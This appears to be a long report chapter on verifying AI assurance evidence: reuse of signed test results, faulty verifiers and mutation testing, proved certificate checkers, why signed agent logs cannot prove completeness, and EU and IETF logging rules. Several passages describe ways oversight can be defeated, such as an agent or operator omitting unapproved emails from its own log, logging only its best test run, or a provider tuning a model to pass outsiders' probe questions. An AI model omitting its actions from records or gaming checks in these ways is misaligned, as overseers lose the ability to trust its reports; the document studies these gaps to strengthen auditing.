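*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out when a signed result is still valid. An authorised signer must have signed it, and it must be a pass that has not expired. The rules for the test and the intended use of the system must not have changed. The digest of every input that the test is supposed to depend on must match the current version.

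To enforce these conditions, they built a release gate, a program that decides whether a new version may be released. They compared it with two simpler gates on nine manipulations or faults. One simpler gate trusts the planner, the program that chooses which tests to repeat. The other checks that every required test has a signed pass and that the release names the current policy.

| Manipulation or fault | Gate that trusts the planner | Gate that checks signatures | Full gate |
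|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips a test after the data changes | Released | Released | Blocked |
| The evidence comes from another deployment | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Someone edits a result after signing | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| The model's own team signs the result | Released | Released | Blocked |
| The evidence has expired | Blocked | Released | Blocked |
| The policy changes before release | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
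| The team claims a lower risk level | Released | Released | Blocked |
| A required test never ran | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| An unlisted input changes | Released | Released | Released |

The full gate blocked eight of the nine changes, compared with three for the signature check and one for the gate that trusts the planner. The full gate missed a change to the definition of the groups in a fairness test, because nobody had listed that definition as an input. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla assume that authorised signers report what they measured and that nobody has stolen their keys or altered the gate.

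#### A replay of 714 pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied 714 public pipelines that use DVC, a version-control system for data, to find out how often people leave inputs off a step's list. DVC reruns a step only when its listed inputs, settings or definition change. The researchers replayed 38,083 saved versions of these pipelines and compared each step's listed inputs with the code and settings files it appeared to use.

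Reusing results avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of the saved versions, DVC's rule would have reused at least one result after its code or settings had changed. This happened at least once in 218 pipelines (31%). Evaluation steps had the highest share of reused results that were out of date, at 4.9%, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation.

Most of these changes were probably harmless. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and confirmed an unlisted input in 36. In 14 of those, the change could plausibly have altered the result, which suggests that about 1.2% of saved versions relied on an out-of-date result that mattered. The researchers also tried to rerun 40 cases, but only three gave usable comparisons, and the output had changed in one of them. But the analysis can't detect every input, so the 3.3% is a lower bound, and public projects may not resemble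 commercial ones.

One of the pipelines belongs to the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which uses it to value homes for tax. In January 2024, its developers corrected a line in the program that measures how fair the valuations are. The old line capped estimates at 1 instead of raising lower ones to 1. The pipeline didn't list that program as an input, so DVC would have kept the old fairness results. The replay found outdated reuse in 83 of the 264 versions before August 2024, when the developers added the missing programs to the list, and in none of the 141 versions that followed.

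A program can make much of this list by tracing references between code files. In the replay, this cut the share of versions that reused outdated results from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of steps that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%.

Spot checks are less effective. If an operator repeats a random fraction ρ of reused tests, an unlisted input that affects n releases goes unnoticed with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 10% of tests repeated and ten affected releases, this probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the replay, repeating 10% of reused steps and listing each missing input when it was found reduced outdated reuse by at most 22%.

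The list of inputs should also include policies. *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?* (2026) tested this with Make, a program that reruns steps when their inputs change. Make produced correct and properly supported results in 18 of 24 scenarios when the approval policy was listed as an input, and in 14 when it wasn't. Without the policy listed, Make failed on all four ordinary policy changes. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register in which each result also has a review date and, for high-stakes claims, a list of events that would invalidate it. A minor change might then require only a person's review, while a major one would require a new test.

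#### Models that change behind the same name

All these checks need a digest of the tested system, which an outsider can't compute for a model that runs on its provider's servers. If the best published score in the small pipeline, 151, belongs to such a model, the firm may be comparing itself with a system that no longer exists. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a provider can change the weights, hidden instructions or safety filters without changing the model's name. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

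OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" with its models' replies, which gives users some information about the configuration behind them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this fingerprint over two months, across six model names. They concluded that none of the names was stable enough to identify the system that someone had tested, not even the dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. *Silent Updates* (2026) sets a related standard for providers, which is that an outsider should be able to connect the model on sale to a particular published safety evaluation.

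Outsiders can ask a model the same questions repeatedly and watch for changes in its answers without the provider's help. Ristea and Mavroudis see this as a useful complement to attestation by the provider. But they warn that a provider who knows the questions could adjust a new version of the model to answer them as the old one did.

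## How do we know that the verifier itself works?

Every check described so far ends with a program returning a verdict, and most readers see only that verdict. Suppose the firm in the small pipeline sends its model's 200 answers and its score to a testing company. The company's verifier marks the answers again, compares the total with the published score of 143, and returns "passed". A signature can show a customer who issued the verdict, but a customer who relies on it also needs to know whether the verifier really marked the answers, and a signature can't show that.

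### What a signature on a verdict adds

SLSA's *Verification Summary* sets out a standard format for signed verdicts. Each one states that a verifier evaluated an artifact, together with other signed statements about it, against a policy, which is a written set of rules. For the firm's score, the main fields might look like this:

| Field | In the small pipeline | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
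| Verifier | The testing company's program | Who issued the verdict |
| Time | 3 March, 10:15 | When the verifier reached it |
| Artifact and its digest | The score file | Which bytes the verdict covers |
| Policy and its digest | "The published score must match the recomputed one" | Which rules the verifier applied |
| Other statements and their digests | The firm's signed statement about its model | Which evidence the verifier received |
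| Result | Passed | The verdict |

The digests tie the verdict to one score and one version of the policy, so the firm can't attach it to another score or claim that it met stricter rules.

Under SLSA's definition, people who trust the verifier don't have to evaluate the artifact themselves. A publisher can therefore show that somebody checked its build without revealing confidential details. But readers who can't see the evidence can't repeat the check, and nothing in the format proves that the verifier ran it. A program that always returned "passed" could fill in every field, because it could copy the artifact's digest from the request.

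A list of evidence has the same weakness. In *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling transactions between AI agents, each verdict lists the evidence that the verifier relied on. The protocol assumes that the verifier reports this list correctly and treats verifiers that misreport it as a separate class of attacker.

### What independence requires

A verifier is most useful when it shares as little as possible with the system it checks. Sharing any of these four things can undermine it:

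| Shared element | Danger | In the small pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Both programs make the same mistake | The testing company runs the firm's own scoring program, which marks blank answers as correct |
| Keys | The operator can issue its own verdicts | The firm has a copy of the testing company's private key |
| Administration | The operator can replace the verifier or hide bad verdicts | The verifier runs on the firm's server |
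| Source of data | The verifier can check only the operator's account of events | The verifier reads nothing but the controller's log |

Comparing keys is the easiest way to check whether a witness is independent of a log's producer, but one person can hold two different keys. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), which proposes a format for recording decisions about what an AI system may do, sets three conditions for an independent witness. The witness must have a different identity from the producer and a different key, and the people checking the log must have explicitly accepted the witness as independent. Software can confirm that the keys differ, but people must decide whether to accept a witness using outside facts, such as who owns the companies that run the producer and the witness.

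*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) emphasizes who runs the verifier. Its design lets customers export their records and check them with an independent tool, without using the vendor's systems. Otherwise, customers would be relying on the vendor to confirm its own account. The paper also warns against assuming that a set of records is complete because each record passes, a mistake that the designers made and later fixed.

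A separate source of data is the hardest to arrange. Without one, even a verifier with its own code, keys and administrators can't detect what the controller leaves out.

### Passing without checking

An honest, independent verifier can still have bugs. One kind that is especially hard to notice is when the verifier reports a pass without having examined anything. The rule "every request gets an answer" holds in a system that never receives a request. Similarly, a verifier that compares nothing finds no mismatches, so its verdict looks the same as if it had compared everything and found that it all matched.

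*CVE-2022-35929 Detail*, published by the US National Vulnerability Database in August 2022, describes a bug of this kind in cosign, Sigstore's program for signing and checking software. When a user tried to verify one type of attestation, cosign reported success if the software had a validly signed attestation of another type but none of the requested type. For example, one package had a signed vulnerability report but no signed list of components, and cosign still reported success when a user tried to verify the list. Version 1.10.1 fixed the bug.

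A related bug appeared in another cosign command in 2026. According to *GHSA-w6c6-c85g-mmv6* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, the command could report "Verified OK" for a signed attestation that had the wrong type or contents it couldn't read. Cosign's developers fixed this in versions 3.0.6 and 2.6.3. In both cases, the signature was valid but didn't prove what the user was trying to check.

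Programs that mark AI agents' work have similar faults. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the marking programs for 267 tasks from agent benchmarks and removed 45 tasks because of confirmed errors in the programs or their answer keys. In 35 of the 45, the program counted skipped tests as passed.

One remedy is to allow results other than "pass" and "fail". Abak's format has separate results for missing evidence, a check that couldn't run, and evidence that doesn't settle the question. None of them counts as a pass. This helps only if the verifier detects that it hasn't made the check, and cosign didn't detect this.

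### Testing every refusal

In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) measured how well one verifier's tests covered its ability to reject bundles. The verifier is part of VAC, Hill's system for publishing results from AI agents. Each VAC bundle lists its files and their digests, some headline numbers, and the checks that recompute those numbers. VAC copies accepted bundles into a public registry.

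An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, audited VAC and found eight faulty bundles that it accepted. Five had false headline numbers, including one that claimed 9,999 where the evidence supported 3. The digests matched, and the verifier reported that it had recomputed the results, but it had not compared anything. After fixing this, Hill found four more false bundles that passed because of the same kind of defect. In two of those cases, the verifier correctly implemented a written specification that allowed the error.

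Hill then used mutation testing, deliberately changing a program to see whether its tests fail. Suppose a verifier can refuse a bundle for a missing file, a changed digest or a wrong total. A tester deletes the code that refuses wrong totals and runs the tests. If at least one test fails, the tests cover that refusal; otherwise, it could stop working without anyone noticing.

VAC's verifier had 112 refusals, which are points in its code where it could reject a bundle. Its test suite had 114 ordinary tests and 16 tampered bundles that the verifier was supposed to reject. Hill deleted the refusals one at a time, and the tests caught 37 of the deletions but missed the other 75, about two-thirds. The verifier had rejected all 16 tampered bundles before any deletions, so its 100% detection rate on them would not have revealed this gap in the tests.

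On their own, the tampered bundles exposed only ten deletions, and they could never have exposed more than 16, because each bundle can expose at most one. Deleting a refusal lets a tampered bundle through only if that bundle triggers no other refusal. As the verifier grows, a developer who adds one bundle for each imagined attack can therefore easily end up with more refusals than bundles to test them.

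Hill next compared the effect of fixing the known bugs with that of testing every refusal:

| Stage | Refusals | Deletions noticed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fixing the four bugs | 112 | 37 | 33% |
| After fixing them and adding a tampered bundle for each | 119 | 39 | 33% |
| After also adding 75 tests for untested refusals | 119 | 112 | 94% |

The bug fixes closed four holes but left coverage of the original 112 refusals at 37. They also required seven new refusals, only two of which the tests covered. The 75 additional tests had a much larger effect, partly because Hill designed them to fail when particular refusals were deleted. Because the comparison is between 75 tests and four bug fixes, it doesn't show which is the better use of a developer's time.

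A later version reached 143 out of 143, excluding three refusals that no bundle could trigger. D'Erme then found another faulty bundle that this version accepted. The verifier had no refusal for that fault, so mutation testing had nothing to delete. It can show that existing refusals work, but not that the list of refusals is complete.

Hill wrote the verifier, the measuring tools and the projects that supplied the bundles, so D'Erme's audit is the only outside evidence. Hill also reports seven occasions when the measuring tools showed success without measuring anything. In one case, a tool gave a score of 119 out of 119 because some tests were already failing before Hill deleted anything from the verifier, and the tool counted those failures as detections of each deletion. It now stops unless every test passes on the unaltered verifier.

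### Refusing for the wrong reason

A verifier can also reject a tampered bundle for the wrong reason. When someone downloaded VAC using the default Windows settings of Git, a version-control program, the download changed the files' line endings and therefore their digests. The verifier still rejected all 20 of the tampered bundles that VAC had by then, so counting those rejections would not have revealed a problem. But it no longer gave the intended reason for 14 of them, and it also rejected the honest bundle.

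Yin and colleagues included enough valid and invalid work in their tests to expose a verifier that always accepts or always rejects. They then asked 19 language models to write verifiers for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, these verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In detailed records for nine models, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected everything.

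On tasks in simulated environments, the verifiers written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted none of the deliberate attacks, but they accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. Many of the faulty verifiers in the study required something the task didn't, such as a particular format. The models often missed this because they tested their verifiers on solutions that met the same unnecessary requirement, or never confirmed that any valid solution passed.

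### Structure and meaning

A verifier may make every check correctly and still accept a false statement, because checking a record's structure is different from checking its meaning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of check in *Actions with Receipts*. Their system, EC-Agent, links each claim in an agent's answer to a source passage and to a digest of the steps that produced the answer. The structural part of the verifier checks whether the claim appears in the recorded answer, the passage matches the source, and the steps are unchanged. Another part decides whether the passage supports the claim.

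The simplest support rule matches words. It accepts a claim if the passage contains the whole claim or at least half of its distinct words. Suppose the passage reads "The new model answered 143 questions correctly" and the claim is the same sentence with 153 in place of 143. Six of the claim's seven words match, so the rule accepts the false claim.

The researchers took 16 valid records from a question-answering test and altered each in ten ways. Nine of the alterations were structural, such as a changed quotation, a reordered event or missing evidence. The verifier rejected these in all 144 trials. The tenth used misleading text that still satisfied the word-matching rule, and the verifier accepted it in all 16 trials.

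A larger test shows why the structural checks have to be linked. The researchers moved genuine pieces between records, such as by pairing a real citation with a claim from another answer. The verifier detected 18% of the transplanted claims when it checked the citation and the log separately. Giving the citation and the log a shared run number raised this to 23%, and EC-Agent's combined digest raised it to 99%.

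Checking whether a passage supported a claim was less reliable. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled, the word-matching rule accepted 32% of unsupported claims. A stricter rule, which also compared numbers, names and dates and checked for contradictions, accepted 7%. On kinds of error not used to develop it, the stricter rule accepted 9.4% of unsupported claims, while a language model acting as judge accepted 12.5%. Hu and colleagues also assume that the programs recording the run do not falsify the record.

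*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. Its verifier retrieves the cited material and uses a mechanical check where one applies. Otherwise, it asks a language model whether the material supports the claim. The model receives the claim and the source but not the conversation in which another agent proposed the claim, so that agent's reasoning can't influence the result. A signed verdict should include which kind of check the verifier used, because a recomputed digest and a model's judgment deserve different amounts of trust.

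*EIO-Agents* (2026) proposes a standard record for agent evaluations that includes these limits. Its verifier rebuilds the record from the supplied evidence and compares the two versions. In one example, changing a recommendation from "block" to "pass" made three checks fail. But a valid record doesn't establish that the evidence came from a real run, or even that a claim marked "proven" is true.

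### Checkers proved correct

Tests check a verifier on only some inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote checkers and proved them correct. The checkers examine answers from solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to logical problems. A proposed solution is easy to test, but an answer of "no solution exists" gives people nothing to inspect, so the solver must also supply a certificate that records its reasoning.

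Suppose two switches, A and B, must meet four conditions:

1. A is on or B is on.
2. A is on or B is off.
3. A is off or B is on.
4. A is off or B is off.

If A were off, the first condition would need B on and the second would need B off, so A must be on. But then the third condition needs B on and the fourth needs B off, so no setting works. A certificate lists steps like these and the conditions each one uses. The checker only has to follow the steps, so it can be far simpler than the solver, and simple enough to prove correct.

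The proof shows that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the problem the checker read has no solution. For most kinds of certificate, the agents wrote two checkers with separate code and used different proof software for each. People reviewed the specifications, which define what the checkers must do, but not the code or the proofs. The two checkers for certificates like the one above agreed on all 14,555 test cases, including about 3,200 invalid ones that both rejected. The project also found three existing checkers that accepted false certificates.

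Mutation testing showed what the proofs did not cover. Philipp's project made 500 small changes to verified code in the checkers and 14 other programs. Of the 492 altered versions that compiled, the proof software rejected 396, or 80%. Some of the other 96 were harmless, because they behaved like the original or only rejected more certificates. But some affected the final step, in which the checker prints its verdict, and the proof did not cover that step. The proof software at first accepted all six changes written for it, and one altered checker printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. After the agents extended the proof to this step, the proof software rejected all 23 changes tested there, including the original six.

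Errors can also enter before the proved code runs. One program that reads numerical problems into a checker had not been proved correct. The agents' original tests missed 15 of 18 errors deliberately inserted into it, and three of those could have produced false results. In one, the program confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The project added 101 tests, which now catch all 18.

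The project then tested the safeguards around the checkers by planting defects of several kinds:

| Planted defect | Tried | Passed before fixes |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Forbidden change to a specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden gap in a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Altered code for printing verdicts | 3 | 3 |

The proved checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software around them let through 14 of the other 17 defects. After repairs, that software stopped all 17, though this result covers only the defects that the repairs targeted. Philipp notes that the safeguards still run under the agents' own user account. The project doesn't yet have separate administration, so an agent that deliberately tried to disable the safeguards might succeed.

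Separate code is also less independent here than it appears, because nearly all the agents used the same model. Different proof software limits the damage from shared mistakes in the proofs, but not from shared mistakes in specifications or reviews. One specification failed four of its six reviews, although the project's own validation software had reported complete success every time.

Proving a verifier correct shows only that it matches its specification, and the specification can be wrong. Two of the false bundles in Hill's study passed because VAC's specification allowed them, so a verifier proved to match that specification would have accepted them too. A checker can also correctly accept a certificate for the wrong problem. Philipp's project found a solver that ignored some of the commands in its input and then produced a valid certificate for the altered problem. One of the proved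 checkers accepted the certificate because it was given only the altered problem. The project's checkers for that kind of input avoid this by reading the original problem themselves and requiring the certificate to match it.

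## Why can an intact, signed log still leave a claim unproved?

Suppose the firm in the small pipeline signs its log, anchors the latest digest with an outside party, and sends the log to a customer whose verifier has no bugs. The log shows one scoring run with 143 correct answers, and every check passes. The firm also says it ran the test only once. The customer can't confirm this, because a controller that ran the test five times and logged only the best run could have produced the same log.

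Zhao formalizes this problem in a short argument about which records can settle a claim. The argument doesn't depend on any weakness in the cryptography, so better signatures wouldn't solve it.

### Claims that records can settle

Zhao's main example is a firm whose agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this claim as it stands, because the firm doesn't specify which emails it covers, what counts as approval, or where to look.

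A claim is auditable, in Zhao's definition, when it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

| Element | In the email example |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must approve each email before the agent sends it, in a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's digest |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March 2026 |
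| Records and their writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | How the auditor gets from the records to a verdict |

A grant is a permission issued by an authorization server, a program that handles permissions separately from the agent. The mail gateway is a server that every outgoing email has to pass through.

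The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. A claim such as "our agent is safe" does not meet the definition because it names no policy that an auditor could compare with the records. Zhao adapted the definition from ISAE 3000, a standard that requires professional auditors to check, before accepting a job, whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can obtain the evidence.

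The decision rule has three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** The records establish that the agent took an action covered by the claim and that the action broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** The records show that they captured every action covered by the claim, and every one of those actions met the policy.
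- **Undecidable:** The records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao's proofs rest on a simple model of who writes what:

- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action that it didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as the mail gateway, is outside the audited party's control. It accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge its records.
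- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave that approval.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

Two histories of the same month are possible. In one, the agent sent two emails, A and B, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sent email C without a grant and left it out of its log.

| | Two emails sent | Three emails sent |
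|---|---|---|
| Entries in the agent's log | A, B | A, B |
| Log's latest digest and signature | Valid | Identical and valid |
| Entries in the gateway's log | A, B | A, B, C |
| Did every email have a grant? | Yes | No |

An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same thing in both cases. Zhao calls a decision rule sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. The central lemma is that a sound rule must return "undecidable" whenever two possible histories leave the same records and the claim is true in only one of them. The rule uses only the records, so it must give the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for the history with three emails, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the history with two.

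Reviewers faced the same difficulty with Waks and Glocker's folder, which held one scoring run. Zhao's version of the problem applies more generally, to any claim about everything an agent did.

A corollary about coverage extends the lemma from one pair of histories to all of them. If the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record that the auditor reads, a sound rule can never return "supported". Adding an unapproved email that the agent doesn't log to any history in which the claim is true makes the claim false but leaves the records the same, so the lemma applies.

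The corollary on integrity and completeness covers signed logs. Under the same condition, signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the log's digests can't justify "supported" either, because they protect only entries that the audited party has written. Email C never had an entry, so leaving it out changed no digest and invalidated no signature. Even a fully trustworthy outside party would hold the same digest in both histories.

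### Refuting a claim takes less evidence

One unapproved email refutes the claim that a person approved every email. Zhao proves this for policies that require a grant. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete log of grants has none covering it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records. The auditor can reach that verdict even if half of the other records are missing.

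Support is harder to establish because the auditor has to rule out violations that left no trace in the agent's log. That requires an independent record in which any violation would have appeared, such as the log of a gateway that no email can bypass. The auditor also has to match every delivery in that record to a grant.

This asymmetry comes from the word "every", and it reverses for a claim that something happened at least once. One reliable record can support the claim that the agent emailed the firm's lawyer on 4 March, but refuting it requires a complete record of that day's emails. In the small pipeline, the log is therefore much better evidence that the model scored 143 at least once than that the firm ran the test only once.

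The asymmetry also gives operators an incentive to lose incriminating logs. If a log of grants would have exposed a violation, losing it changes the verdict from "contradicted" to "undecidable". Zhao says auditors should report a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict. That helps only if the finding has consequences, and Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing.

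### The email case

Zhao works through five states of the evidence for the March claim:

| What the auditor has | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which include an approval step | March claim undecidable | Settings don't show what the agent sent |
| An email of 4 March, with the same recipient and attachment digest in all three logs | This email met the policy | A person approved it three seconds before the agent sent it |
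| An email of 6 March to a press address, with a confirmation in the agent's chat window | March claim contradicted | The complete log of grants has none for this email |
| An email whose log entry names no grant, sent in an hour for which the log of grants is lost | This email undecidable | The lost log may have held the grant |
| A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Fourth email undecidable | The gateway doesn't show who sent it |

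The press email is the one that refutes the claim. The agent's log records that somebody clicked "confirm", but the agent's own software wrote that entry. A further corollary is that no sound rule can return "supported" unless independent records show that a person approved the action and its details, because the same entry could exist in a history where nobody approved anything. Even a genuine grant would show only that someone approved the email, not that they understood what they were sending.

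The contradiction holds only if the log of grants is complete for the period in which someone could have approved the press email. The firm lost an hour of that log in a storage migration. If that hour had fallen within the period, the claim about the press email would have been undecidable too.

The signed log of three emails has an intact hash chain and a valid signature, yet the gateway delivered four emails with attachments from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover. The log may have lost the entry, or someone may have removed it and rebuilt the chain, since nobody outside the firm holds an earlier digest that would reveal the change. Or a person may have used the same account, in which case the agent's log could be complete.

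The gateway log therefore reveals a discrepancy that no check of the signed log could find, but doesn't resolve it. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each email. If that record showed that the agent sent the fourth email, and the log of grants was complete, the email would refute the claim as surely as the press email does.

Zhao constructed all these records for teaching and didn't run an agent. Zhao writes that "our case measures nothing", so the chapter doesn't estimate how often logs omit actions or how well auditors would apply the method. Zhao suggests a test in which researchers plant known violations, delete records or re-sign a shortened log, and count the correct verdicts. Nobody has published that test, although Dai and colleagues have measured how well a record kept outside the controller exposes false logs.

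### Which assumptions matter

The lemma is hard to dispute because it amounts to little more than the fact that a rule can't distinguish between cases with identical evidence. Any serious disagreement has to be about whether the model fits a particular deployment.

The most important condition is that the agent could have acted without changing any independent record. It plainly could have for scoring runs on the firm's own computer. For emails, that depends on whether the gateway is the only way out. An agent that can also post files to a website might send the same documents without the gateway recording anything. The March claim would still be true, because it covers only emails.

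Independence also depends on whom the auditor suspects. In the email case, the identity team runs the authorization server and the IT department runs the gateway, so both are independent of the team that runs the agent. But all three belong to the same firm, so a customer who distrusts the whole firm can't treat any of their three records as independent. That customer would need an outside record, such as one from the people who received the emails.

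Controllers can fabricate entries, so the assumption that the audited party never invents an action might seem too generous. Dropping it would strengthen the conclusion about signed logs, because more histories would fit the same records, but it would weaken some contradictions. In the email case, the gateway shows that someone sent the press email from the agent's account, but the evidence that the agent sent it comes from the agent's own log. The assumption seems reasonable there, since a team would rarely invent evidence against itself.

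The model allows a false approval in the agent's log because it prohibits only invented actions. If it also prohibited invented approvals, a confirmation in the log would be reliable evidence that a person had confirmed, and the corollary about approvals would fail.

Zhao's rule must also be right in every history that fits the records, however unlikely. Financial auditors usually work with samples and tolerate small errors, but Zhao sets aside both practices. An undecidable claim may therefore still be likely to be true, and a customer might reasonably accept one from a firm with a good reputation and little to gain from lying. But the customer would then be relying on the firm's reputation, and the signed log would have added little.

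A signed log is still useful because it commits the signer to one account. Once the auditor holds the signed log of three emails, the team can't quietly add the fourth after learning what the gateway recorded. The auditor can show the team the discrepancy, and the team can't easily deny having supplied that version, because it is signed. An outside copy of the digest also exposes later edits, whether by the team or by someone else. If the log were unsigned and anyone could revise it, the auditor might never learn that it had differed from the gateway's record.

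### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

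Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence, a test of completeness or an independent writer. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the neighbouring articles don't require them for logs either. Providers and users of high-risk systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and providers must give authorities access on a reasoned request. The AI system itself generates these logs, so an authority could receive the kind of record that Zhao's corollaries are about. Article 15 requires resilience against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter how a system works, but it doesn't address an operator that edits its own log.

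The duties are law, but they don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, sets two starting dates for the chapter's requirements:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Under the earlier schedule, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by the new dates generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, so many agents will fall outside these rules.

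The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office other ways to discover omissions. For the systems it supervises, the office can inspect premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to retain documents. It can also fine companies for supplying incomplete or misleading information. An inspector might find evidence of an unlogged action elsewhere in the company, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to create that evidence in advance.

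### What the standards and drafts require

The EU gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage in September 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the standard's scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. This public summary doesn't mention tamper evidence, completeness or independent writers, and the detailed requirements aren't freely available. A European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is also unfinished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) links both documents to Article 12.

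*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing systems for identity and permissions can cover agents. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted the proposal, now called AIMS, but it is still a draft. The July version, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), requires tamper-evident audit records and enough monitoring to reconstruct what an agent did. It doesn't say how an auditor should test whether the records are complete.

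AIMS does separate approvals from the agent. A click in the agent's own interface counts as authorization only if it is tied to a grant from the authorization server, a distinction that decided the press email case. But AIMS doesn't require a second record of the agent's actions. Zhao also points out that AIMS's minimum log fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields couldn't show whether the agent had complied with P-7. Each organisation has to write its own policy and compliance criteria.

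Two other drafts were written by individuals and are not endorsed by the IETF. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a file format for records of agent sessions, with a required hash chain and an optional signature. The draft lists "completeness" among the properties it proves, but defines it to mean that no entries were inserted into or deleted from the chain, which this report calls integrity. Stone later acknowledges that an agent in control of its own logging can build a false but consistent chain from the start, and recommends separate logging software for uses that need high assurance.

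AIVS also leaves each action's inputs and outputs out of the digests, so that software can shorten long outputs without breaking the chain. In the email case, someone could change the recorded recipient and the chain would still verify. Each file comes with its own verifier, so a customer who runs it is trusting a program supplied by the party being checked. Stone offers a separately distributed verifier as an alternative.

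*RER Run Artifact Format* (Cardillo, 2026) requires both a hash chain and signatures. The chain covers a digest of each event's contents, so an operator can withhold a confidential email and an auditor could still check it later. Cardillo writes that a sealed record's integrity doesn't depend on trusting the operator. This is true for a reader who already has a copy, but an operator that holds the key could seal a different version for everyone else.

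Cardillo is clearer than Stone about completeness. The RER draft states that the software can omit events before signing or record events that never happened, and that assurance against this has to come from elsewhere. One suggestion is to compare the record with the other parties' records, which would give the auditor something like Zhao's gateway log.

| Document | Status | Tamper evidence | Completeness | Independent writer |
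|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | No test required | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in September 2026 | Not in the public summary | Not in the public summary | Not in the public summary |
| AIMS | IETF working-group draft | Required | Must allow reconstruction, but no test | Required for grants, not for actions |
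| AIVS | Individual draft, expires 8 March 2027 | Hash chain required, signature optional | Covers only entries in the chain | Separate logging recommended for high assurance |
| RER | Individual draft, expires 14 December 2026 | Hash chain and signatures required | Explicitly not established | Outside records suggested as a check |

Another draft on the IETF's site describes an audit architecture in which each participant in an interaction writes its own records, with independent third-party logging as an option. This is closer to Zhao's recommendation that guidance should name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and have operators routinely compare the two records. Zhao would limit the second record to the fields that the decision rule needs, because a complete independent account of an agent's emails would also be a detailed record of the agent's users.

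## What does a second record, kept outside the controller, catch?

In Zhao's email case, a mail gateway recorded a fourth email that was missing from the agent's signed log. An agent that edits code or trains models usually has no such gateway, so an independent record exists only if somebody sets one up. Dai and colleagues set one up for coding agents and measured how many false and missing entries it exposed in the controllers' records. They were testing their own system, but they registered their predictions before the experiments and reported the ones that failed.

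### What agent frameworks keep today

The sixteen frameworks in their audit include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, in versions no newer than August 2026. The researchers had a model place each framework on a scale, to show how far it was from keeping a record that an outsider could check:

| Level | What the framework keeps | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No lasting record, or one that the controller rewrites or deletes in normal use | 14 |
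| 1 | A record that the controller only adds to | 2 |
| 2 | A second record, written outside the controller and compared with the first | 0 |
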